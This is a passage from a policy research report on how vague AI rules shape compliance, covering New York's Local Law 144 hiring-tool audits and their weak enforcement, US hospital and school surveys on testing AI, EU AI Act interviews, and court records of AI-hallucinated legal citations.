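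Managers divided an imaginary AI budget among six purposes, and the control and treatment groups together gave an average of 14.6% to developing a strategy. The general law raised that share by 3 percentage points, or about a fifth, mostly by reducing the shares for training current employees and buying AI products. Research on administrative burden would predict roughly this shift of effort toward working out what to do. Patients would be worse off if a clinic funded its AI strategy by not training its doctors to use its AI scribe.

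All four texts made managers attach more importance to safety. When asked who was mainly responsible for ethical problems with AI in their business, 38.6% of managers named managers, 20.9% vendors, 17.2% engineers, 16.9% government agencies and 3.9% the courts. Most of the texts did not change these answers much, which means many managers already expected to carry the responsibility themselves.

The fall in planned adoption came mainly from firms with less than $10 million in annual revenue. That supports the prediction that small organisations give up on tools more readily, but the survey excluded businesses with fewer than 50 employees, so it would not have covered the twelve-person clinic. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, written by the same team, notes that the findings concern intent, not actual behaviour. In 2019 a firm usually had to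 set out to adopt AI, but today a receptionist can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, whatever the manager intends.

To test vagueness directly, researchers could give half of a group of doctors a definite rule, such as comparing every drug and dose in the draft with the recording, and tell the rest to check the draft "appropriately". They could plant the same errors in both groups' drafts and count how many each group caught. Some of the errors would have to be ones the definite rule doesn't mention, because doctors who follow a list may stop looking for anything else. There is reasonable evidence that vagueness gives people room to do less, but without such a test there is no good estimate of how much less they do when they check an AI system.

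### Whether help makes up for complexity

The best evidence that help works comes from an experiment on a US tax credit for low earners. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax authority to study 35,050 people who had not claimed the credit and had already ignored one letter. A second letter led 22% to claim. A complicated version of the letter drew a 14% response and a simpler one 23%, and adding the amount of money available raised the response to 31%. Attempts to reduce stigma or fear of an audit did not help.

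In *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) had staff at the tax preparation company H&R Block offer to fill in much of the federal student aid form for low-income families, using their tax returns. Among high school seniors whose families got this offer, 36% completed two years of college within the next three years, compared with 28% in the control group. Other families received an estimate of the aid they could get but no help with the form, and their results did not improve.

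For a regulator, sending a person to clinics seems sounder than sending them a short letter. Even with the best letter, 69% of people did not get money they only had to ask for. A clinic has a weaker motive to respond, because a safety check takes up its time and mainly benefits someone else.

A bigger obstacle to applying these results to AI is that the centre has not decided how many errors are too many, so nobody can fill in that answer for the clinic. The tax preparer knew what a correct form looked like and already had most of the numbers. Help of this kind can reduce compliance costs, but it reduces learning costs only where an answer exists. A regulator could still take over the parts of the job that resemble a tax form, for example by sending each clinic a safety document with the product's legal status and tested error rates already filled in.

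The study of the AI Act classification tool is the closest equivalent inside an organisation. The tool offered definitions, worked examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details. Definitions and examples were the most popular. Only 9% of the 67 people who used the tool alone clicked for the expert's details, yet having an expert available was rated highest of any kind of support. People seem to value having an expert available even if they rarely need one, which suggests that one adviser could serve many small firms.

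Even with the tool, 21 of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions, most often with whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment. In the earlier sessions, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone. Schnitzer and colleagues had no comparison group working without the tool and did not report how many classifications were right, so the study is better evidence of what people want than of what makes them more accurate. They argue that employees working without colleagues' help resemble staff at a small firm. This is only partly true, because most of the 11 they observed were data specialists or engineers, and two legal experts had already checked that the tool's questions were legally correct.

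The European Commission now offers everyone something similar, a checklist of six questions in its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The second question is about the system's intended purpose, which is whatever the provider's documentation specifies, so a deployer with poor documentation may not get past it. A firm that answers all six will know whether the heaviest duties apply to its system. If they do, the firm must give the people overseeing the system the "necessary" competence, and neither a checklist nor a helpful tax preparer can supply a ready answer to what that means.

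## What happened when New York employers decided whether the law applied

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers in the city to have independent bias audits of certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial AI systems. The duties are fairly definite, but each employer decides whether its own tool is covered.

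*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a covered employer must do. Every year the employer must have an outside auditor compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and post the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a human to assess them instead, but the employer has to agree only where another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a city agency, wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

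The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.4 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, though the employer might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

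### The same tool inside and outside the law

New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* covers a tool if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and employers use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Groves and colleagues knew of no product that fully replaces human judgement in hiring, so in practice whether the law applies depends almost entirely on the words "substantially assist".

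Suppose a retailer leases machine-learning software that scores each job applicant from 0 to 100. The score is a simplified output, and the retailer uses it to choose whom to interview, so the software meets the first parts of the definition. The retailer must then apply a test from DCWP's rules: the software meets the full definition only if the retailer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The table applies this test to five ways of using the software.

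| How the retailer uses the score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| It rejects everyone below 60 without reading their applications | Yes, because nothing else counts |
| The score counts for 40%, experience 30% and references 30% | Yes, because the score weighs most |
| The score counts for 30%, experience 35% and references 35% | No |
| All three count equally | No |
| A recruiter draws up a shortlist, then drops anyone who scored below 60 | Yes, because the score overrules the recruiter |

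An applicant would fill in the same form in all five cases. Unlike "reasonable care", this test is quite precise, and anyone who knew the retailer's weights could apply it quickly. But recruiters probably don't work with written percentages. A manager may sincerely believe that the score is just one factor even if nobody with a low score ever gets an interview. Applicants have no formal way to challenge the retailer's conclusion. Providers that exempt themselves from the EU's high-risk rules at least have to document why.

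DCWP had warning of this problem. Many speakers at its January 2023 hearing on the revised rules focused on the narrowed definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023). Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 written comments from that round. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" criterion because employers could use it to declare themselves out of scope. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and DCWP did. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral. The criterion can also be defended, since an annual audit seems excessive for a score that hardly affects anyone's chances.

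### 391 employers and 18 audits

Four months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), measured how much evidence of compliance a job applicant could find. They recruited 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers and their pages on LinkedIn and the job site Indeed. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for an audit report and a notice about automated tools. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what they had missed.

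They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had published both.

The study can't show how many of the 373 employers without a visible audit, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law, because outsiders don't know how many of them had to publish anything. An employer may use no covered tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have judged its tool out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers not to publish. It may also have complied in ways that are hard to see, by emailing its notices to applicants or posting its documents somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an organisation is breaking a law or has decided that the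 law doesn't cover it.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two sent audits, and one said it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs to comply. Some employers had also posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool whose score counts for more than any other factor. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

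The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, restaurants or other small employers. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent after someone applied.

### What outsiders can learn from a published audit

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a team that included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, searched for much longer. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), they spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software.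 Not all such software scores applicants, so the real gap is probably smaller than these two figures suggest.

Readers often couldn't tell whether an audit described the employer's own hiring. DCWP's rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers set different pass marks. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. The rules also let auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, as they did in 16% of the reports. In some of those reports, auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool treats people.

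Missing data caused more trouble. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and x more applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

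In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. If the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. With the rate for men still at 50%, the impact ratio for women could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. If all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, which is an extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If they resembled the known applicants in sex and race, the figure would be 28%. An audit that leaves out many people may therefore provide almost no reassurance, even if it reports a ratio of 0.9.

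Employers may also publish mainly the audits with favourable results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market have ratios below that threshold. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The later collection looks less selective, since 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, but they show that some employers publish unfavourable results.

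An employer has a good reason not to publish an audit. In 2024 Wright and colleagues pointed out that an unfavorable audit could help a federal regulator or a private claimant build a discrimination case. New York employers can be liable for a tool's discriminatory effects even if they adopted it to make hiring more consistent, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client that publishing is riskier than not publishing.

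Auditors also struggle to get the data they need. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of whom offered audits or related services. The law puts the duty on the employer, largely because most vendors are based outside the city's jurisdiction, but the vendor often holds the data. One interviewee described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors to obtain it, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements. One client had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the US population is split about evenly. A small employer is unlikely to get data from a vendor that can resist a professional auditor.

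The law did have some good effects. One interviewee said that audits had led clients to think about responsible AI and document their systems. But the auditors interviewed also sell advice on responsible AI, so they may be too optimistic about how much their clients have changed.

### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review's method and findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives a similar account from the employers' side.

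DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. One company may account for several of them. DCWP had not used its Enforcement Workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise it lacked.

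DCWP chose the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of companies with published audits. Its review therefore could not catch an employer that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to it and so had published no audit. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

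DCWP relied mainly on complaints, which seldom reached it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by calling with complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never got to DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, the staff made 12 test calls, and DCWP received two real complaints in two years.

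In its response, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

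Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. It is not yet clear whether this has led to penalties under Local Law 144. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still treated the Comptroller's findings as the law's main recent development.

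The scope test appears unchanged. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* gives 5 July 2023 as the adopted rule's effective date. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) keeps the 2021 definition and only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. The city also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, and state auditors examined this arrangement in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

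### Why there are so few audits

Perhaps most employers use no covered tool. Some surely don't, and at least one stopped using its tools in New York because of the law. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some auditors' clients paid to audit covered tools and then published nothing. The 23 employers that said the law did not apply to them could have meant that they had no such tool or that they had one and judged it out of scope.

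The scope test probably caused part of the shortfall. The statements about not relying "solely" on a tool suggest that some employers misread the test, and several auditors told Groves and colleagues that it was too open to interpretation, though auditors would get more work from a broader law. The data can't show whether employers misread the test honestly or because it suited them. The data also can't show how many more employers would have published audits under a clearer test, because the city has never tried one.

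The evidence for weak enforcement is better. All 32 companies had published audits, so a mistaken belief that the law didn't cover them can't explain the faults in those audits. DCWP missed nearly all of the suspected faults. Gerchick and colleagues also found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though the law requires a new audit every year a tool is in use. Some employers may have stopped using their tools or moved the reports, but nobody seems to have been keeping track.

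Low penalties are hard to separate from weak enforcement. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation could cost up to $547,500 a year, but an employer that puts its chance of paying at 1% faces an expected penalty of only $5,475. Multiplying either the fine or the chance of paying it by ten would raise the expected penalty to $54,750, and the city has tried neither. The law also doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant, so employers can't easily calculate the maximum penalty.

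DCWP could learn much more by choosing a hundred employers at random and asking each which tools it uses and how the scores affect its decisions. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. DCWP could then count how many employers had no tool, how many had a tool the law doesn't cover, and how many had a covered tool without an audit. Until someone does such a survey, null compliance also hides the law's effect on discrimination, because nobody can compare the tools employers audit with those they don't.

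Wright and colleagues would instead change the law's definition to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. An outsider could then tell from the vendor's product description whether the law applied. But employers would have less reason to limit their reliance on the score, and a small firm that barely looks at it would have to pay for an audit. Given how little anyone can verify under the present test, the change still seems worthwhile, particularly if a vendor could have one audit done for all its small customers.

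### Leaving it to the applicant

Because employers decided for themselves whether the law applied and DCWP waited for complaints, job applicants were left to notice violations. An applicant would have to learn that the employer used a tool, find out how much weight the score carried, and discover that no valid audit existed. The second step is practically impossible from outside the company. An applicant who suspected a violation would then have to get a complaint to the right agency.

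Many of the students could not get past the first step of finding a notice or an audit, although they had training and were looking for nothing else. They clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. None of the audits that Wright and colleagues examined explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who understood an impact ratio would still not know whether human recruiters were any fairer, because employers don't have to audit them.

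Research on administrative burden calls these learning and compliance costs, but here they fall on the affected person, who gains little by bearing them. Someone who needs work is unlikely to spend an evening checking an employer's legal position, and may fear that a complaint would hurt their chances of being hired. A successful complaint could lead to a fine for the employer but wouldn't get the applicant the job. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the burden of proof alone would make a successful complaint impossible.

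Local Law 144 also gives applicants no right of their own to sue. In October 2026, the mayor announced a bill that would let people sue companies over unfair business practices (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue*, 2026). Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits* reports that the bill may not pass. Even if the bill covered hiring, applicants would still need to know that a tool had scored them and how the employer had used the result.

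One would therefore expect few complaints whether or not employers obey the law. DCWP nevertheless saw no sign of widespread non-compliance, and it rejected the recommendation to find out why so few people complain.

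## What surveys show about unequal capacity

Outsiders could not tell how employers in New York had judged their hiring tools, but surveys let researchers ask organisations directly which AI tools they use and how they check them. The largest surveys cover US hospitals and schools. In both groups, organisations with fewer resources generally report less checking or less preparation.

### Which hospitals test their models

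The hospital surveys are most detailed on predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient's chance of falling or being readmitted. In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. The University of Minnesota, where Nong works, points out that hospitals with less money tend to buy off-the-shelf models, which may not suit local patients.

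*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) provides newer federal figures, drawn from an annual American Hospital Association survey. The association sends the survey to every hospital's chief executive, and the head of IT typically answers it. In 2024, 2,253 hospitals responded, 51% of those eligible, down from 58% in 2023. Hospitals were asked what share of their predictive models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system".

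In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 74% had tested at least a few for bias. Only 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias. The table shows the results by type of hospital. Its figures seem to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, since they average about 71% and not 82%.

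| Hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring in use, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% | 56% |
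| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% | 62% |

Hospital size mattered less than membership in a system. The largest hospitals were 9 percentage points ahead of the smallest on accuracy, while hospitals in a system were 35 points ahead of independent ones. Critical access hospitals, which are very small and remote, were 15 points behind all others. The federal figures do not separate out safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who can't pay. Government-owned hospitals are probably the nearest category, and they were 19 points behind non-profit ones.

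Most of these gaps grew between 2023 and 2024. The gap in accuracy testing between system and independent hospitals grew from 22 percentage points to 35, because the share that tested rose by 10 points among system hospitals and fell by 3 among independent ones. The figure for independent hospitals is rough, since only about 170 responding independent hospitals used predictive AI.

The wording of the question probably exaggerates this gap. A hospital in a system can count a test as local even if head office ran it on patients in another city, but an independent hospital has to arrange its own. Some large chains may also have given one answer for all their hospitals, which could explain why for-profit hospitals reported such similar figures for accuracy (83%), bias (83%) and monitoring (81%). Still, shared testing is a real advantage of belonging to a system, even when it isn't done on a hospital's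 own patients.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know how many of their models anyone had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know how many anyone had tested for bias. That seems to leave only about 3% that had definitely tested none for accuracy. So when there is no sign of testing, it is usually because the person who knows most about the hospital's IT can't tell whether anyone did it. This is odd, because 97% of hospitals named at least one person or group accountable for evaluating models, most often a special committee.

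All of these figures are self-reported, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a year-long study to an afternoon of spreadsheet work. The real gap is wider than the table shows if large hospitals also test more thoroughly, and narrower if they are only better at documenting what they do.

### Do small hospitals simply use less AI?

A hospital without AI has nothing to test, so a small hospital might test less and still expose fewer patients to a bad model. The federal figures partly support this objection. In 2024, only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. Multiplying those shares by the shares that did not report testing most of their models for accuracy gives:

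- independent hospitals: 37% × 59% ≈ 22%
- hospitals in a system: 86% × 24% ≈ 21%

A patient at a randomly chosen independent hospital was therefore about as likely to encounter largely untested AI as a patient at a randomly chosen system hospital. System hospitals test more, but they also use so much more AI that the two differences roughly cancel out. The chance of encountering AI largely untested for bias was higher at system hospitals, at 33% compared with 26%.

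The objection is weaker for the independent hospitals that do use predictive AI, since most of them did not report testing it. They also seem to use it for more than harmless tasks. About nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict how inpatients' health would develop. Small hospitals make up a large part of the sample, so many of them must have done so.

Small hospitals are also catching up in their use of AI. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals from the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier, and 73% used it to draft notes from consultations. With other hospital characteristics held constant, critical access hospitals were 8 points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but about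 as likely to use generative AI. Independent hospitals still lagged by 24 points for predictive AI and 16 points for generative AI.

A small hospital can start using an AI scribe without building a model or employing a data scientist, which probably explains part of this rapid growth. Testing the scribe hasn't become easier to the same degree. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the 2024 survey asked about local testing only for predictive AI, so the survey can't show how many hospitals had tested their scribes. If small hospitals test scribes as rarely as they test predictive models, their lower use of AI will soon do little to protect patients from untested tools.

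### Training and policies in schools

US school surveys mostly record whether teachers have had AI training and whether the school has a policy, rather than whether anyone has tested a tool, which would be a more direct form of oversight. Training gives teachers a better basis for judging a chatbot, though they may still misjudge it.

The research organisation RAND found that 18% of principals had guidance on AI from their school or district in the 2023–24 school year. The figure was 25% in the lowest-poverty schools and 13% in the highest-poverty schools. According to K-12 Dive, the share of districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 48% a year later. But by then 67% of low-poverty districts had offered training, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts.

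RAND projected from the districts' own plans that the gap would persist in autumn 2025. Education Week (2025) reports that nearly all low-poverty districts were on course to offer training by then. It also quotes a RAND researcher who warned that quality and content could vary between districts, so training might be unequal even if equal shares of low- and high-poverty districts offered it.

A later survey suggests that poorer schools were still behind in early 2026. For *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) invited 73,239 principals to take part between December 2025 and February 2026 and received 1,254 usable responses (1.7%). Principals reported that teachers were using AI in 90% of schools by June 2025, but that staff had received "any professional development training" on it in only 64%.

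Campos and Singleton combined seven measures into an index of how far each school had integrated AI. The measures include written policies, training, teachers' use of AI and whether the school encourages students to use it. A school one standard deviation more disadvantaged than average scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower. This difference is small and seems much smaller than RAND's 28-point gap, but the two results are hard to compare. RAND contrasted districts at different poverty levels on one question, while the index measures both oversight of AI and enthusiasm for it, so a school that examined AI carefully and decided against it would score badly. The gap still remained when the researchers looked only at institutional support.

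The low response rate is a more serious worry. To check for bias, Campos and Singleton offered randomly chosen principals guaranteed payments, which raised the response rate from 1.3% to as much as 1.9%. The gaps stayed about the same, which is reassuring, but over 98% of the principals offered money still didn't respond. Those who responded may be unusually interested in AI.

Written policies are spreading more slowly than AI itself. In spring 2025, 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy on AI, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). In the later survey by Campos and Singleton, 58% of respondents said they had no written policy, which leaves at most 42% with one. The surveys used different samples and questions, so the figures don't prove that progress stopped, but they don't suggest rapid growth.

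Offering training may not be enough. In a national survey of 651 teachers in February and March 2026, 13% were not at all eager to learn more about using AI in their teaching, and 24% were only slightly eager (Education Week, *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, 2026).

### Would the gap survive a clear rule?

Poor organisations lag behind in many things unrelated to vague AI rules. If lack of money causes the gap in checking, a clear rule might not narrow it much, because a hospital that can't afford a data analyst still won't be able to afford one once the rule is clear.

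In the school survey, spending per pupil and spending on administration explained almost none of the gap between richer and poorer schools, while district size explained about 36% of it. Principals' beliefs, enthusiastic teachers and money for AI predicted which schools had done more, but did not explain why disadvantaged schools had done less. Campos and Singleton conclude that a district's capacity to organise the work matters more than its general budget, though nearly two-thirds of the gap remains unexplained.

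Charter and private schools scored 0.23 to 0.44 standard deviations below traditional public schools, even after adjustment for neighbourhood income. They usually lack a district office to write the policy and arrange the training, though they have more freedom to make their own decisions. They may also have other priorities, since a private school can attract families with small classes and printed books.

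Independent hospitals are in a similar position, and they are further behind hospitals in systems than small hospitals are behind large ones. In both fields, belonging to a larger organisation seems to help a great deal. This fits the argument about fixed costs, since a district or hospital system can do the work once for all its members. A central rule could do some of that work for organisations without a parent. The benefit of having a parent organisation suggests that the gap is not only about money, though the link between operating margins and testing shows that money matters too.

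None of these surveys compares organisations under a vague rule with similar ones under a clear rule, so they can't show how much of the gap a clear rule would close. New state requirements for schools may allow a better test. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) describes two states that now require schools to develop AI policies and training. One of them, Ohio, gave districts until July 2026 to adopt a policy. If the gap between rich and poor districts narrows faster in Ohio than in similar states, that would suggest a clear rule helps. Researchers would have to read the policies, though, because a poor district could meet the deadline by copying a neighbour's.

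Hospitals' federal duty to look for biased tools took effect in May 2025, after both surveys that asked about testing. The duty is greater for large hospitals than for small ones, so it could widen the gap even if every hospital obeys it.

### What firms say about the AI Act

Interviews with firms give a better idea of what causes a gap in capacity, but they can't measure it. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed 15 companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025, mostly for 40 to 55 minutes, and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose firms for variety, from banks and carmakers to small technology companies, so the results don't show how common any view is.

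Most interviewees supported the aims of the AI Act but said they were uncertain and fearful about how to apply it. They didn't know which EU or national authority to ask, and worried that official guidance would arrive too late to use. Some companies avoided high-risk AI even when they lost business as a result. Small firms complained most about expense. A legal technology firm wanted a table showing where meeting one EU law's requirements would also meet another's, and preferred not to pay lawyers for it.

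Part of this is now out of date, since the EU has opened its service desk and postponed the high-risk duties. But a service desk can't resolve every uncertainty. An employee of the forklift maker Jungheinrich described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which the provider can't give the deployer all the necessary information because it doesn't know what the deployer will use the system for.

In their interviews, Hacker and colleagues also found that companies' main obstacle was overlapping EU laws, not the AI Act itself. Vagueness is not the only difficulty, because such laws can conflict even when each is clear. For example, one interviewee pointed out that testing a system for fairness often requires sensitive personal data that privacy law restricts. A clearer AI Act wouldn't have solved that problem, although the 2026 amendment has since widened the permission to use such data.

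Uncertainty seems to help large providers and firms that do nothing to comply. Several interviewees noticed clients moving to large providers because the clients assumed that big companies' products were more likely to comply. For a small deployer, this takes less effort than checking and may be reasonable, but a famous brand is little evidence that a tool suits a particular use. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the company Empion, complained that firms trying to comply spend heavily while "others simply ignore it because there are no enforcement authorities yet".

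Companies have an interest in describing regulation as burdensome, and the civil society groups in the study disagreed with some of them, suspecting that "simplification" was often a cover for removing protections. However, several respondents did not want legislators to reopen the Act. They asked for practical instructions, technical standards and templates, which suggests that at least some firms would accept a demanding rule if it were clear how to comply.

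Fairman and Yapp (2005) found a similar pattern in food hygiene at small UK businesses, which had to identify their own hazards and choose their own controls, much as a clinic must do with its AI scribe. Owners tended to wait for an inspector, then treat the inspector's requests as the law's requirements. If the inspector had raised no problems at the last visit, they believed they were complying.

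This supports the idea that small firms cope better with instructions than with self-assessment. It also suggests that rewriting the law may not be enough, because an owner who relies on the inspector may never read the new version. Food businesses at least get inspected, whereas the twelve-person clinic may use its scribe for years without a visit from anyone who knows what to look for, and could easily take the lack of objections for approval.

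### From less checking to more harm

A gap in checking leads to a gap in harm only if the checks find real problems and someone then acts on them. Suppose a share b of AI models work badly on local patients, a share t of hospitals test their model, and a test of a bad model has a probability d of leading the hospital to fix or drop it. The share of hospitals left with a bad model is

b × (1 − t·d)

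In the 2024 accuracy figures, t is 41% for independent hospitals and 76% for those in systems. If b is 10% and d is 50%, both invented numbers, 8.0% of independent hospitals and 6.2% of system hospitals with predictive AI end up with a bad model. The 35-point gap in testing produces a gap of less than 2 points in bad models. If hospitals never act on their tests, d is zero and the gap in bad models disappears.

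The gap could also be much larger. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* notes that a model's performance depends heavily on its training data and may be worse for some patients. If models built elsewhere fit independent hospitals badly twice as often, b is 20% for those hospitals, and 15.9% of them end up with a bad model. The hospitals that test least may therefore be the ones that most need to, but the surveys contain no data on b or d.

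Research on education has the same gap. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None was a high-quality causal study of school students in the United States, and the effect of AI on educational inequality was largely unexamined. In the survey by Campos and Singleton, 55% of principals thought AI had no effect on achievement gaps within their school, but this was their opinion rather than a measured effect.

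Using AI without guidance may harm students. Campos and Singleton cite a high school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which unrestricted access to an AI tutor could harm learning. Guardrails that discouraged students from letting the tutor do the work changed the result. A school with trained staff is more likely to choose the version with guardrails. But a poor school where students hardly use AI might avoid the harm without any policy.

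Measuring unequal harm in hospitals would be laborious but possible. Researchers could take one widely sold model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, collect its scores from hospitals that had tested it and hospitals that hadn't, and compare the scores with what happened to the patients. They would also need to record how doctors used the scores, because a bad prediction can harm patients only if it affects their care.

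## What case records show about individual users

Hospitals and schools can spread AI checks across committees and head offices, but someone still has to read the output and decide whether to trust it. That decision rarely leaves a record. Court filings are an exception, because when a lawyer or litigant cites a case that an AI made up, the judge may investigate and publish what happened.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected court rulings on AI hallucinations in legal filings since April 2025. His public database listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Most entries involve fake citations, and others false quotations or wrong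 accounts of real rulings.

The duty in these cases is unusually clear. Courts don't accept any invented precedents, whereas a hospital may be unsure how many errors in its draft notes are acceptable. Vague rules therefore can't explain most of these failures, at least among lawyers.

### Who gets caught

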